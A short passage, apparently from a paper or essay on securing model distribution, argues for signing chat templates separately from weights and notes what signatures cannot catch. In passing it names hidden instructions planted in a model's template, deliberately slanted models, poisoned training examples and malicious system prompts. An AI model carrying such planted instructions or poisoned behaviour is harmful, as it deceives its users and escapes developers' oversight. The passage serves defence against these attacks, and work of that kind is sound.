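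Developers could sign a model's template separately from its weights. A signature covering the whole model becomes invalid when someone compresses the weights, but compression doesn't require any change to the template. The person who compresses the weights could sign a record of which original they used and how they converted it, so that others could repeat the conversion and compare the results.

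A valid signature identifies who released a file, but it doesn't show that the file is trustworthy. Checking it would reveal that a stranger had added a hidden instruction to a popular model's template. It would not help if the developer had built a slanted model and signed it, or had unknowingly used poisoned examples. It also can't help with malicious system prompts like those of Pham and Le, because a new prompt published under its writer's own name has no earlier version to compare it with.
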